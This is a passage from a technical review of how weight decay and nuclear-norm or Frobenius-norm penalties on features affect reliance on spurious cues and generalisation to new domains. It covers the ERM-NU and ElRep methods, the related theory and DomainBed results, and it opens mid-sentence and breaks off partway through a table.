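where the minimum runs over all features and heads that produce Z. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, attribute this identity to a 2005 paper by Rennie and Srebro and include a proof. A short version starts from the singular value decomposition Z = PSQᵀ, where S holds the singular values and P and Q have perpendicular columns of length 1:

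1. The sum of the singular values is the trace of PᵀΦ(X)WQ.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this trace is at most ‖Φ(X)‖_F‖W‖_F.
3. That product is at most ½(‖Φ(X)‖²_F + ‖W‖²_F), for the same reason that 2ab is at most a² + b².
4. The choice Φ(X) = P√S and W = √SQᵀ reaches the bound, provided there are enough features.

Matrix-completion researchers use the identity to reduce computation. *Geometry of Factored Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2017) points out that using the two squared norms avoids the computationally intensive singular value decomposition that a nuclear norm requires.

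The identity covers only the factors with the smallest penalty, and training still has to find them. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that the local minima of the two problems match, apart from a rank limit set by the factors' dimensions. It also solves a linear example with whitened inputs. If the unpenalised solution has singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, a penalty of 0.4 on both factors subtracts 0.4 from each value, stopping at zero, which leaves 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The same penalty on a single matrix divides every value by 1.4, so all five stay above zero.

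Zhu and colleagues apply the identity to classifiers through the unconstrained-features model, which treats each training example's feature vector as a free variable. The model's penalties, with strength λ_W on the head and λ_H on the features, together act as a nuclear-norm penalty on the scores with strength √(λ_Wλ_H). In this model, moving the penalty from the head to the features does not change the predictions as long as λ_Wλ_H stays constant. For example, if λ_W becomes four times larger and λ_H four times smaller, the features double, the head halves and the scores stay the same.

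Zhu and colleagues prove that, with balanced classes and at least as many features as classes, the best solution gives all training examples of a class the same feature vector, a pattern called neural collapse. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) finds that, without any penalty, gradient descent with very small steps approaches a solution of a minimum-norm separation problem, whose global optimum has the same structure.

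Under collapse, a waterbird on land gets the same features as one on water, but this holds only for the training examples, so it doesn't rule out reliance on the background. Zhu and colleagues also observed collapse in networks trained on random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising. A network could therefore reach the same training features by using the background to classify most examples and memorising the exceptions.

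Two-class tasks such as Waterbirds need only one score per image, so Z is effectively a single column and its nuclear norm is just its length. The network can put the bird and the background into one feature, and the joint penalty then depends only on the size of the total score. In the two-cue example at τ = 0.2, the contributions become 0.53 and 0.25, and their ratio is still about 2.1, as it was without a penalty. Penalizing the features with a nuclear norm instead of the squared Frobenius norm gives the same ratio, because the nuclear and Frobenius norms of a single column are equal. Low rank alone therefore doesn't exclude the background. Low rank could matter more in a dataset with many classes, such as Office-Home with 65, where the scores can occupy many directions.

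If the second penalty is on the weights of a preceding linear layer, mixing the cues restores the head penalty's original preference for the large cue. Decay on both layers then penalizes the length of the vector of combined weights, which has an entry c/σ for each cue. For the same contribution c, the large cue adds 1/25 as much to the squared length as the core cue does, the same ratio as with a head penalty and fixed features.

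Scarvelis and Solomon extend the identity to nonlinear networks, but they penalise sensitivity to small changes in the input. For a linear head, the sensitivity of the scores to the features is the weight matrix, so the head penalty appears unchanged. The other term measures how much the features change when the input changes slightly. A feature could be large yet barely change, so the result does not directly justify penalising feature norms.

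### What limits rescaling in real training

Weight decay on earlier layers is one limit on how far the features can be rescaled. Zhu and colleagues argue that, for bounded inputs, the norms of all the layers' weights bound the norm of the features, so ordinary weight decay penalises the features indirectly. In their experiments, decay on all the weights led to similar collapse and comparable performance to separate penalties on the head and features. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) also simplifies the problem by using separate penalties, but with the squared-error loss.

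Normalisation layers complicate that argument. Batch normalisation subtracts a feature's average over the batch, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a trainable gain and usually adds a trainable offset. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by a positive number has almost no effect on the layer's output, so decay can shrink those weights without limiting the features, whose size depends on the gains and offsets. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) concludes that an ℓ2 penalty has no regularising effect on normalised weights except through the learning rate.

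If weight decay halves the norm of a normalised layer's weights, the gradient doubles, so an ordinary gradient step becomes four times as large relative to the weights. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) measured this relative step size, called the effective learning rate, in networks with batch normalisation. Without decay, the growing weights reduced it by a factor of 10 over the first 50 passes through the data. With decay, it stayed roughly constant within each stage of training. These changes explained nearly all of decay's benefit for generalisation.

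Theories differ on whether the weight norm stabilises. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) derives a steady ratio of gradient to weight that all normalised layers approach. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, solve a small normalised regression model exactly and find that its equilibrium is unstable at a constant learning rate.

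Very strong decay can also disrupt training. In *Weight-norm Criticality*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) trained a ResNet-50 and a language model with increasing decay and saw more frequent jumps in the training loss. In small digit classifiers, the jumps appeared only with normalisation. Even with normalisation, the output layer's scale affects the loss, so decay on the whole network both penalises the head and changes the other layers' learning rate. If an experiment varies whole-network decay, we cannot attribute a gain in worst-group accuracy to the head penalty alone.

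Decay on the gains, by contrast, does limit the size of the features. If batch normalisation without an offset comes just before the head, each feature's variance equals its squared gain, so the sum of the squared gains is the average squared feature norm. Pan and Cao (2023), in *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, analyse this arrangement with decay on both the gains and the head. In the simplified model with one feature per cue, decay on both gives a penalty of 2c, whatever the cue's original scale. If the gains are not decayed, the network can still rescale features through them. If the gains are fixed at 1, every feature has the same variance, so the head penalty is c².

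*Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) treats weight decay on the gains and offsets of batch normalisation as a separate choice and finds it effective only in some architectures, including ResNets. But in a ResNet-50, the gains control the scale of the final features only loosely, because between the last normalisation layer and the classification layer the network adds the output of an earlier layer, sets negative values to zero and averages over the image. Normalisation also can't rebalance two cues that share a feature, because it rescales both by the same factor.

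Training length sets another limit, which can be calculated in the one-cue model. If the training objective is a loss that depends only on ab plus the penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²), the loss changes a² and b² at equal rates, while the penalty shrinks each in proportion to its size. The gap between a² and b² therefore falls as e^(−2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Kobayashi and colleagues prove the matrix version, in which the gap between the two squared norms and the nuclear norm also vanishes exponentially.

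With λ = 0.0001, a learning rate of 0.001 and 10,000 steps, t is 10 and the gap shrinks by 0.2%. A common momentum setting, which makes steps about ten times larger, would raise this to about 2%. With λ = 1, the gap would practically disappear. A penalty on the head alone causes equally slow rescaling when λ = 0.0001. Starting from a = b = √2, the difference between b² and a² grows by about 0.004.

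Long pretraining can bring half the sum of two matrices' squared Frobenius norms much closer to the nuclear norm of their product. Kobayashi and colleagues found the two quantities almost equal for pairs of matrices that attention layers multiply together in the published weights of LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They also trained smaller models with AdamW, which applies decay outside the loss, and found that stronger decay went with lower rank. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that the standard theory assumes a penalty inside the loss. Kobayashi and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, both kinds of decay have matching equilibria, though at different penalty strengths.

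Pretrained features already have a scale, which short fine-tuning may hardly change. If the feature scale b is 10 and the head weight a is 0.1, a small gradient step changes their product almost entirely through the head, whose contribution is b²/a² = 10,000 times that of the features. Shi and colleagues also started from pretrained features, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with a trainable head. Their penalty acts directly on feature values and can be much stronger than ordinary weight decay, so the slow rates above need not apply. Tracking the norms of the head and the features would show how much of the penalty's fall came from rescaling.

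For short fine-tuning with weak decay, the penalties calculated for fixed features are therefore the better guide to the effect of a head penalty, which still favours large-scale cues. With strong penalties or long training, the effect depends on whether anything limits the other part of the model, and whether that limit applies to weights or to feature values. Limiting weights can preserve the preference for large-scale cues, while limiting feature values removes it. Under either limit, the spurious cue can still be the more predictive one.

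Rescaling the features can affect a later refit of the head, even if it leaves the current predictions unchanged. If a feature penalty makes all the features ten times smaller, a head refit with an ℓ2 penalty needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions. Because the ℓ2 penalty squares the weights, it becomes 100 times larger at the same strength setting, so a setting tuned on the original features no longer has the same effect.

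## How do nuclear-norm and Frobenius-norm penalties on features work in practice?

Two published methods penalise the features while the whole network trains. The first, ERM-NU, comes from Shi and colleagues and minimises

loss + λ‖Φ(X)‖∗,

where the loss is the ordinary classification loss and the penalty is the nuclear norm of a batch's features, multiplied by a strength λ. The second, ElRep, comes from Wen and colleagues and adds a squared Frobenius norm:

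loss + λ₁‖Φ(X)‖∗ + λ₂‖Φ(X)‖²_F.

Neither penalty uses class, group or domain labels.

### One training step

With a ResNet-50 and a batch of 32 images, a training step has five parts:

1. The network computes 2,048 features for each image, which gives a matrix with 32 rows and 2,048 columns.
2. The head turns the features into class scores, and the scores give the average classification loss.
3. A singular value decomposition writes the feature matrix as PSQᵀ, with the singular values on the diagonal of S.
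4. The program adds λ times the sum of the singular values to the loss. ElRep also adds λ₂ times the sum of their squares, which equals the squared Frobenius norm.
5. Backpropagation computes the gradients, and the optimiser updates the weights. The penalty's own gradient reaches only the weights that produce the features, so it affects the head indirectly.

In Shi and colleagues' code, the nuclear-norm penalty adds two lines to ordinary training and doesn't change how the trained network runs. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025), which uses a nuclear norm on features to detect unfamiliar inputs, describes the decomposition as computationally demanding and replaces it with a faster approximation. With only 32 rows, though, the decomposition should take little computation compared with a pass through a ResNet-50.

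The small batch also limits the rank of the feature matrix, which is at most 32 for 32 images, however many directions the features occupy over the whole dataset. Shi and colleagues assume a batch larger than the number of features when they describe the method, but their default batch is 32 and they search sizes up to 64. Each step therefore penalises the directions in which a few dozen images differ. A batch of that size leaves out most of DomainNet's 345 classes.

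The right value of λ also depends on the batch size, because their code averages the loss over the batch but not the penalty. Duplicating every image in the batch leaves the loss unchanged but multiplies the nuclear norm by √2. If the added images instead have features orthogonal to those of the original images, the nuclear norm can double.

### What each norm does to the singular values

The gradient of the nuclear norm with respect to the features is PQᵀ, provided that no singular value is zero. This matrix has the same singular directions as the features, but all its singular values are 1, so a gradient step shrinks every singular value of the features by the same amount. The gradient of the squared Frobenius norm is 2PSQᵀ, so a gradient step shrinks each singular value in proportion to its size.

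The effect is easiest to see when the classification loss is replaced by the squared distance to the original matrix Y. *A Singular Value Thresholding Algorithm for Matrix Completion* (Cai, Candès and Shen, 2008) proves that the matrix X minimising ½‖X − Y‖²_F + τ‖X‖∗ has the same singular directions as Y, with τ subtracted from each singular value and any negative result set to zero. The penalty λ₂‖X‖²_F instead divides every singular value by 1 + 2λ₂. With both penalties, the subtraction comes first and the division second. The table uses τ = λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.5.

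| Penalty | Singular values | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 4, 2, 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Nuclear norm | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1.6 |
| Squared Frobenius norm | 2.5, 2, 1, 0.25 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.6 |

The nuclear-norm penalty reduces the largest singular value by a fifth and the smallest to zero. The squared Frobenius penalty halves all four singular values and sets none to zero. Stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest, measures how evenly the features spread over their directions. The Frobenius penalty doesn't change stable rank here because it scales every singular value equally.

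*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) shows the same contrast when the norms are increased instead of penalized. Gradient steps that increased the nuclear norm of a rank-one matrix spread out its singular values, while steps that increased the Frobenius norm left its effective rank at one.

Network training is more complicated because removing a direction that helps classification raises the classification loss, and each update changes the features of every image at once. The nuclear norm also has a kink where a singular value reaches zero, so ordinary gradient steps tend to shrink a direction to nearly zero without removing it completely.

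The combined penalty predates ElRep. *Low Rank Regularization* (2018), a review, lists it as elastic-net regularisation of singular values, named after a regression method that penalises both the absolute values and the squares of the coefficients. ElRep shrinks a direction with singular value s with strength λ₁ + 2λ₂s, so the Frobenius part is larger than the nuclear-norm part when s exceeds λ₁/(2λ₂). Wen and colleagues searched λ₁ from 0.0001 to 0.001 and λ₂ from 0.00001 to 0.0001, so this threshold ranges from 0.5 to 50, and either penalty can dominate depending on the setting.

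### Why a low-rank fit might drop the background

Shi and colleagues' main hypothesis is that spurious features correlate less with the label than core features do. If so, a network that must fit the labels with few directions should keep the core features and drop the spurious ones.

For example, suppose a batch has 16 waterbirds and 16 landbirds, with one bird of each kind on the wrong background, and every feature vector has length 1. If each of the four combinations of bird and background has its own perpendicular direction, the singular values are √15, √15, 1 and 1, and the nuclear norm is about 9.7. If the features encode only the kind of bird, using two perpendicular directions, the norm falls to 8. It also falls to 8 if they encode only the background in the same way.

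The penalty is therefore the same whether the features separate the birds or the backgrounds, so any preference has to come from the classification loss. Features that separate the birds allow a loss near zero. Features that separate only the backgrounds get two of the 32 images wrong, and the lowest average loss they allow is about 0.23. The hypothesis works in this batch, but the preference for the bird comes entirely from those two images.

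Shi and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic task with two inputs. The sign of the core input always matched the label, while the sign of the spurious input matched it 70% of the time in training and 30% in testing. Linear features with ordinary training reached 76% accuracy on the shifted data, and the nuclear norm raised this to 94%. The task suits the hypothesis well, since the core input is perfectly reliable and each input takes up one direction. (They also prove a result for a linear model with many features of both kinds.)

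### Why ElRep adds the Frobenius norm

Wen and colleagues worry that the nuclear norm alone may drop core features as well. They compare it to the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute values of the coefficients. When two useful features are strongly correlated, the lasso may keep one and set the other's coefficient to zero. A classifier that did the same might recognise a bird by its head, ignore the wing, and fail when something hides the head. The elastic net tends to keep both features because it also penalises the squared coefficients, and this penalty is smaller when the features share the weight.

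Heat maps for one photograph, a seabird on a land background, illustrate this. With ordinary training, the highlighted area includes the background. With the nuclear-norm penalty alone, it is mostly the bird's head, and with both penalties it covers the head and the wing.

The comparison with the lasso has a weakness, because the nuclear norm already depends on the correlation between features. Suppose two feature columns have length 1 and correlation ρ, and the network multiplies them by positive strengths a and b. The nuclear norm of the pair is

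√(a² + b² + 2ab√(1 − ρ²)).

If the columns are uncorrelated, the nuclear norm equals a + b, the lasso penalty. If they are identical, it equals √(a² + b²). With a total strength a + b = 2, the penalty for using one feature alone is 2 at any correlation. The penalty for an equal split is 2 when ρ = 0, about 1.69 when ρ = 0.9, and 1.41 when ρ = 1. So in this two-feature model the nuclear norm encourages the network to keep both the head and the wing when the two are strongly correlated, which is the case that worried Wen and colleagues. The squared Frobenius norm favours an equal split at every correlation, with a penalty of 2 compared with 4 for one feature alone.

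Unfortunately, the same calculation applies to the bird and the background. If the background matches the bird 95% of the time and the classes are balanced, their correlation is 0.9, and the nuclear-norm penalty is lower when the model uses both than when it uses the bird alone. Only the loss on the mismatched examples counteracts this.

Wen and colleagues found a similar trade-off for the added squared penalty in a synthetic test, where they penalised one coefficient per feature and averaged the results over 50 trials.

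| Penalty on the coefficients | Error in the unseen domain | Core coefficients set to zero | Spurious coefficients set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9 | not reported | not reported |
| ℓ1 | 12.8 | 49% | 68% |
| Squared ℓ2 | 13.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Both | 11.8 | 35% | 56% |

The second penalty kept more core features and more spurious ones. Error still fell slightly, but the differences in error among the three penalties are small compared with their reported standard errors of about 4. Most of the improvement came from adding a penalty, whichever one was used.

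### When the spurious feature survives instead

Shi and colleagues compare features by their correlation with the label, but a rank penalty also depends on how many directions a feature needs. In the batch of 32 birds, suppose recognising the bird takes eight perpendicular directions, one for each of eight species with four images each. The nuclear norm is then 16, while the background still needs only two directions and has a norm of 8. Using the background instead of the bird lowers the penalty by 8λ but raises the classification loss by 0.23, so the total loss is lower with the background once λ exceeds about 0.03, even though the bird is still the better predictor of the label.

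In *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on digits with coloured backgrounds and on corrupted photographs, varying how often the colour or corruption matched the label. Stronger spurious correlations went with a lower effective rank of the features, which they compute as the entropy of the normalised singular values. They then lowered the rank with a penalty that makes the features more correlated with one another.

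The rank penalty sharply reduced accuracy on examples that contradict the spurious cue. In one test, where the colour matched the digit in only 60% of the training images, accuracy on the contradicting test images fell from 97.8% with ordinary training to 38.2% with the penalty. Accuracy on the matching images fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. The digit was by far the more reliable cue, as Shi and colleagues assume, yet the low-rank network still relied on the colour.

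Park and colleagues also trained a decoder to reconstruct images from the features of networks trained with a 95% colour match. The decoder reproduced both digit and colour when the network had been trained without the penalty. When the penalty was used, the decoder drew a blurred digit, often the one usually paired with that colour. The features had lost the core information, so retraining the head could not recover it.

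The same thing happened to a lesser degree when they trained networks without labels and then fitted a linear head. In classifying faces by gender, with age as the spurious attribute, accuracy on the contradicting examples fell from 36.4% to 26.6%. In classifying heavy makeup in CelebA, with gender as the spurious attribute, it fell from 46.9% to 43.9%. These results are weaker evidence about ERM-NU than the supervised ones, because these networks were trained without a classification loss to help preserve the core features.

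Unlike the nuclear norm, Park and colleagues' penalty directly rewards correlation between features and ignores their size, so its ideal solution puts everything into one direction. The digit experiments also used a penalty strength of 50. They show the effect of severe pressure towards low rank, and a mild nuclear-norm penalty might never have that effect.

They also tried a nuclear norm in a method that uses a deliberately biased network to find the contradicting examples, then gives those examples more weight when training a second head. With the nuclear norm, final accuracy on contradicting examples was 53.9% on the face task and 52.1% on the makeup task, compared with 53.0% and 50.1% using an ordinary network to find the examples, and 59.5% and 58.4% using their own rank penalty. The nuclear norm seems to have made the network only slightly better at finding these examples, which is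 weak evidence that it increased the bias.

Raising the rank isn't a reliable fix either. Park and colleagues report that making the features less correlated did not remove the bias from their networks. Some domain adaptation methods, however, do maximise a nuclear norm. *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification* (2025) describes one that maximises the nuclear norm of a batch's class predictions to stop the network from assigning examples of small classes to the majority class.

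### ERM-NU on unseen domains

Shi and colleagues' main evidence comes from the five DomainBed datasets. They fine-tuned a whole ResNet-50 for each hidden domain, with three random seeds. They selected models by accuracy on a held-out 20% of the training domains, so they did not use the hidden domain for tuning. The default λ was 0.01, and they searched randomly between about 0.003 and 0.03.

They added the penalty to ERM and to SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps to find a flatter minimum of the loss.

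| Dataset | ERM | ERM-NU | SWAD | SWAD with nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.3 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 68.1 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 49.6 | 50.0 | 52.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 43.4 | 46.5 | 47.1 |
| Average | 63.3 | 65.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 |

All ten differences favour the penalty, but their sizes vary widely. Terra Incognita and DomainNet account for about 70% of the gain over ERM. The 3.5-point gain on Terra Incognita is uncertain because the ERM result there has a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard errors on DomainNet are only 0.1 points. On PACS, accuracy rose by 2.7 points on art paintings and fell on the other three domains. The penalty also raised the average accuracy of Mixup, which trains on blends of images, by about 1.2 points.

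The ERM and SWAD figures come from earlier papers, so small differences in tuning or software could account for part of the gap. Adding MIRO, which keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network, to SWAD worked better than adding the nuclear norm, reaching an average of 68.1. No method in the comparison isolates the effect of an ℓ2 penalty on the head.

These are average accuracies on unseen domains, so they don't show accuracy for individual groups. Terra Incognita, which has the largest gain, is perhaps the closest to a test of spurious backgrounds, since each camera repeatedly photographs the same scene. Wen and colleagues found that ElRep raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on all three of their datasets.

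Shi and colleagues also varied λ and computed the stable rank of the features on the hidden domains. As λ grew, the stable rank fell, while accuracy first rose and then fell. Even without the penalty, the stable rank was about 50 on VLCS and just over 100 on DomainNet, which is low for a network with 2,048 features.

Rescaling the features against the head would have left stable rank unchanged. Because it fell, the penalty evidently changed the shape of the features, whether or not it also changed their size. Shi and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in accuracy to a moderate penalty removing spurious features and a strong one starting to remove core features. The results fit that explanation, but most helpful regularisers produce a similar curve, and stable rank can't be used to tell which features were removed.

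### Later results with the nuclear norm

In *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*, Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024) tested the nuclear norm on four of the same datasets. They used different training settings and averaged over five seeds, so their accuracies can be compared with one another but not with those above.

| Dataset | ERM | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 70.4 | 71.5 | 72.2 |
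| PACS | 85.2 | 83.7 | 85.5 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.9 | 34.6 | 48.6 |
| VLCS | 78.6 | 47.3 | 80.0 |

At λ = 0.1 the penalty improved all four averages by 0.3 to 1.8 points, which agrees reasonably well with Shi and colleagues' results. At λ = 0.01, their default, accuracy fell sharply on some domains, including drops from 97% to 32% on one VLCS domain and from 81% to 14% on another. Accuracy on one Terra Incognita camera fell from 39% to 22% at both strengths, so the dataset's average at λ = 0.1 understates the gains of 4 to 10 points on the other three cameras.

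These failures look like training runs that went wrong. Too strong a penalty can't explain them, since a setting ten times stronger worked on most of the same domains. Whatever the cause, the results give little support for a default λ that works across training set-ups. Zhong and colleagues themselves object that choosing λ requires either prior knowledge of the features or several full training runs, which is unrealistic for large datasets.

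## Does theory show that penalising features generalises better to new domains?

The available proofs do not show that penalising features works better in new domains than penalising the head's weights. They do show that the penalty's formula, such as a sum of squares or a count of nonzero entries, can decide whether a classifier works in a new domain. The published feature penalties change both the formula and what it is applied to, because they use a nuclear norm on features, whereas ordinary training uses a sum of squares on weights.

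### A theorem about low-rank features

Shi and colleagues prove that, in a simple data model, limiting the rank of the features gives perfect accuracy in a new domain, while an ℓ2 penalty does far worse than guessing. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and d features, of which r are core and the rest spurious. A feature's signed value is its value times the label, so it is positive when the feature points to the right class.

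- A core feature's signed value is uniform between 0 and 1 in every domain, so it always points to the right class. Its average is 0.5.
- A spurious feature has the same range of magnitudes, but its signed value is positive with probability ½ + γ in training and only ½ − γ in the new domain. Its average is γ in training and −γ in the new domain.

The features are independent of one another given the label, and γ lies between 3/√r and ½. The network multiplies feature j by a trainable strength wⱼ, and the head adds up the results with every head weight fixed at 1. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of training the strengths:

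- **ℓ2 penalty:** minimise the average logistic loss plus (λ/2)Σwⱼ².
- **Rank limit:** minimise the average logistic loss with at most B nonzero strengths. In a batch with more examples than features, each nonzero strength adds one to the rank of the feature matrix.

Their Proposition 3 assumes unlimited training data, so the result does not depend on overfitting. It also requires that B is at most r, that λ is not too small, and that d exceeds r + r/γ². Since γ is below ½, this last condition means that spurious features outnumber core features by more than four to one. Under these assumptions, the best rank-limited classifier is 100% accurate in the new domain, while the best ℓ2 classifier has accuracy of at most exp(−r/10).

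Suppose r = 100 and γ = 0.4. The theorem then applies only with more than 625 spurious features. With 626, it limits the ℓ2 classifier's accuracy to about 0.005%. The ℓ2 penalty makes each feature's strength roughly proportional to its average signed value, so the ratio of core to spurious strengths is about 5 to 4. With strengths of 0.05 and 0.04, the core features add 100 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5 to the average signed score in training, and the spurious features add about 626 × 0.4 × 0.04 = 10. In the new domain the spurious contribution changes sign, so the average falls from 12.5 to −7.5. The score's standard deviation is only about 0.44, so almost every prediction is wrong.

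A classifier with a strength of 0.25 on each core feature and zero elsewhere would reach the same average score of 12.5 in training and make no mistakes in the new domain. Whether training produces this classifier depends on how the penalty measures size.

| Measure of size | Core features only | All 726 features |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nonzero strengths | 100 | 726 |
| Sum of absolute strengths | 25 | 30 |
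| Nuclear norm of the features, divided by the square root of a large batch size | 8.4 | 12.3 |
| Sum of squared strengths | 6.25 | 1.25 |

Only the sum of squares is smaller for the classifier that fails. Many small strengths add little to a sum of squares, so the ℓ2 penalty favours spreading the score over hundreds of weak features.

The general proof for the ℓ2 penalty has three steps:

1. By symmetry and convexity, all core features get the same strength α and all spurious features get the same strength β.
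2. At the optimum, the penalty's pull on each strength balances the loss's push. This gives α/β < 3/(4γ), so the spurious strength cannot be much smaller than the core one.
3. With enough spurious features, the average score in the new domain is therefore negative. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities strays from its average, gives exp(−r/10).

Under the rank limit, a solution that used a spurious feature would have to leave out at least one core feature, because B is at most r. Moving the strength from the spurious feature to that core feature would lower the loss.

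### What the theorem compares

Both penalties act on the same strengths, so the theorem compares only the shapes of the penalties. If we fixed the strengths at 1 and trained the head instead, only the variable names in the equations would change. An ℓ2 penalty on the head would fail in the same way, and a limit on the number of nonzero head weights would succeed.

Shi and colleagues call this objective ERM with weight decay, but in their model the ℓ2 penalty is also a squared Frobenius penalty on the features. Every feature, core or spurious, has a mean square of 1/3, so the sum of squared strengths is exactly three times the average squared norm of the feature vector. Their theorem therefore counts against the Frobenius part of ElRep, at least when that part is used alone.

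Where the penalty is applied would matter if the features were not equally scaled. If the spurious features were five times larger, a penalty on the sum of absolute strengths would make the network use them first, because a small strength on one of them would have a large effect on the score. A nuclear norm penalty on the feature values would lead to the same predictions as before, since the network could divide the strengths on the spurious features by five and recover the original features.

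The theorem also covers the rank limit, whereas ERM-NU uses the nuclear norm. The table suggests that the nuclear norm would lead to the same choice here. The reason can be seen with a simpler penalty, the sum of absolute strengths λ₁Σ|wⱼ|. Let s be the average steepness of the loss. Raising a core strength lowers the loss at a rate of about 0.5s, and training continues until this rate equals λ₁. Raising an unused spurious strength would then lower the loss at a rate of 0.4s, or 0.8λ₁, but increase the penalty at a rate of λ₁, so the spurious strengths stay at zero.

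Adding a squared penalty (λ₂/2)Σwⱼ² weakens this protection. The penalty's slope with respect to a core strength becomes λ₁ + λ₂α, so the loss must be steeper at the optimum to balance it. In the example, the model starts using spurious features once λ₂α exceeds about a quarter of λ₁.

The rank limit must be no larger than the number of core features, a number nobody knows for a real dataset. In the example, a limit somewhat above that does little harm. If the strengths keep their ratio of 5 to 4, the average score in the new domain stays positive until the limit allows about 156 spurious features alongside the 100 core ones.

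As stated, the rank-limited problem has no best solution, because the core features classify every example correctly and larger strengths always lower the loss. Adding the same ℓ2 penalty ensures that a best solution exists. The exchange argument still holds, because moving a strength from one feature to another leaves the sum of squares unchanged.

In the example, the classifier would still fail at the usual λ of 0.0001, where the strengths would be about 0.046 and 0.037. The proof's inequalities hold only if λ is at least about 0.4, thousands of times larger, but this lower limit comes from the proof technique.

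The assumptions about the data are a more serious restriction. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that independent, uniform features are a strong assumption and that a linear model cannot fully explain results on datasets such as DomainNet. The exchange argument also works only if each core feature is more reliable than each spurious one. If the spurious features were more reliable, they would fill the limited places instead, by the same argument.

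The theorem does not cover their two-dimensional simulation, in which the nuclear norm raised accuracy in the new domain from 0.76 to 0.94. The simulation has one core input and one spurious input with γ = 0.2, and at that value the theorem requires more than 225 core features. A single spurious input can tilt the boundary between the classes but cannot reverse most predictions, so ERM still scored 76% rather than close to zero.

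The boundary's tilt can be calculated from the reported accuracies if the boundary is a straight line through the origin. Let t be the spurious input's weight divided by the core input's weight. When t is at most 1, the error is 0.35t in the new domain and 0.15t in training. The reported accuracies correspond to t of about 0.69 for ERM and 0.17 with the nuclear norm, so the training errors would be about 10% and 3%. Shi and colleagues describe both training accuracies as nearly perfect, but under this assumption ERM stopped well short of the core-only boundary, which makes no errors in either domain. The penalty may therefore have helped by improving an incomplete fit to the training data.

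### ElRep's two theoretical results

Wen and colleagues offer two results in support of ElRep. Both are about linear regression with a weight vector θ on given inputs, which corresponds to a head on fixed features.

Theorem 5.1 limits the error in the training domains. There are T domains with n examples each, and the same true weights θ* generate the labels in all of them. The objective adds λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂ to the squared error. (The second norm is not squared here, although it is in ElRep itself.) With high probability, the average excess error is at most

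Õ(σR√Tr(Σ) / √(nT)) + Õ(κ⁴R² Tr(Σ) / (nT)).

Here σ measures the label noise, R is the ℓ1 norm of θ*, Σ is an upper bound on the covariance matrices of the inputs, and κ describes how heavy the inputs' tails are. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. With four times as many examples, the first term halves and the second falls to a quarter.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the penalty does not hurt predictions on data like the training data. In their proof, they set λ₁ and λ₂ in proportion to the noise, with values that shrink as the dataset grows, so a fixed penalty on a fixed dataset could still do harm. They leave the new domain to future work because analysing it would require further assumptions about how that domain differs.

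Proposition 5.2 concerns two features with correlation ρ. Suppose ordinary least squares gives them positive weights θ̂ᵢ < θ̂ⱼ. The lasso keeps both features only if

λ₁ < (1 + ρ)θ̂ᵢ.

The elastic net, which adds (λ₂/2)‖θ‖₂², keeps both if

λ₁ < [(1 + λ₂ − ρ²)θ̂ᵢ + λ₂ρθ̂ⱼ] / (1 + λ₂ − ρ).

The second threshold is always higher. For example, when ρ = 0.8, the estimates are 0.2 and 0.6, and λ₂ = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.36 and about 0.59. Both methods drop the two features together at λ₁ = 0.76.

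| λ₁ | Lasso weights | Elastic-net weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 and 0.60 | 0.26 and 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 and 0.43 | 0.13 and 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 and 0.26 | 0.04 and 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0 and 0.06 | 0 and 0.04 |

Keeping both features is useful if they are a bird's head and wing, but the weaker one could equally be the background. At λ₁ = 0.5, the lasso would remove the background, while the elastic net would give it a quarter of the weight it gives the bird. The formulas don't include domains, so they apply equally to both cases. The gap between the thresholds widens as the correlation grows.

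Wen and colleagues connect these regression results to ElRep through a thought experiment that treats a penalty on the representation as the dual of a penalty on the head's weights. The analogy is imperfect even for the shape of the penalty, because the nuclear norm, unlike the lasso, is already smaller when strongly correlated features share a score.

### Overfitting in ElRep's simulation

ElRep's simulation does include an unseen domain. It has three training domains with 120 examples each, and the model has 500 coefficients: 100 for core features, 300 for spurious features that depend only on the domain, and 100 for "nuanced" features, which depend on both the domain and the parameter behind the core features. The head is again fixed, and the penalties act on the coefficients. The table compares the mean squared errors in the unseen domain, given earlier, with those in the training domains,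 and includes the reported standard errors.

| Penalty | Training | New examples from the training domains | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.0009 | 29.3 ± 10.6 | 63.9 ± 23.6 |
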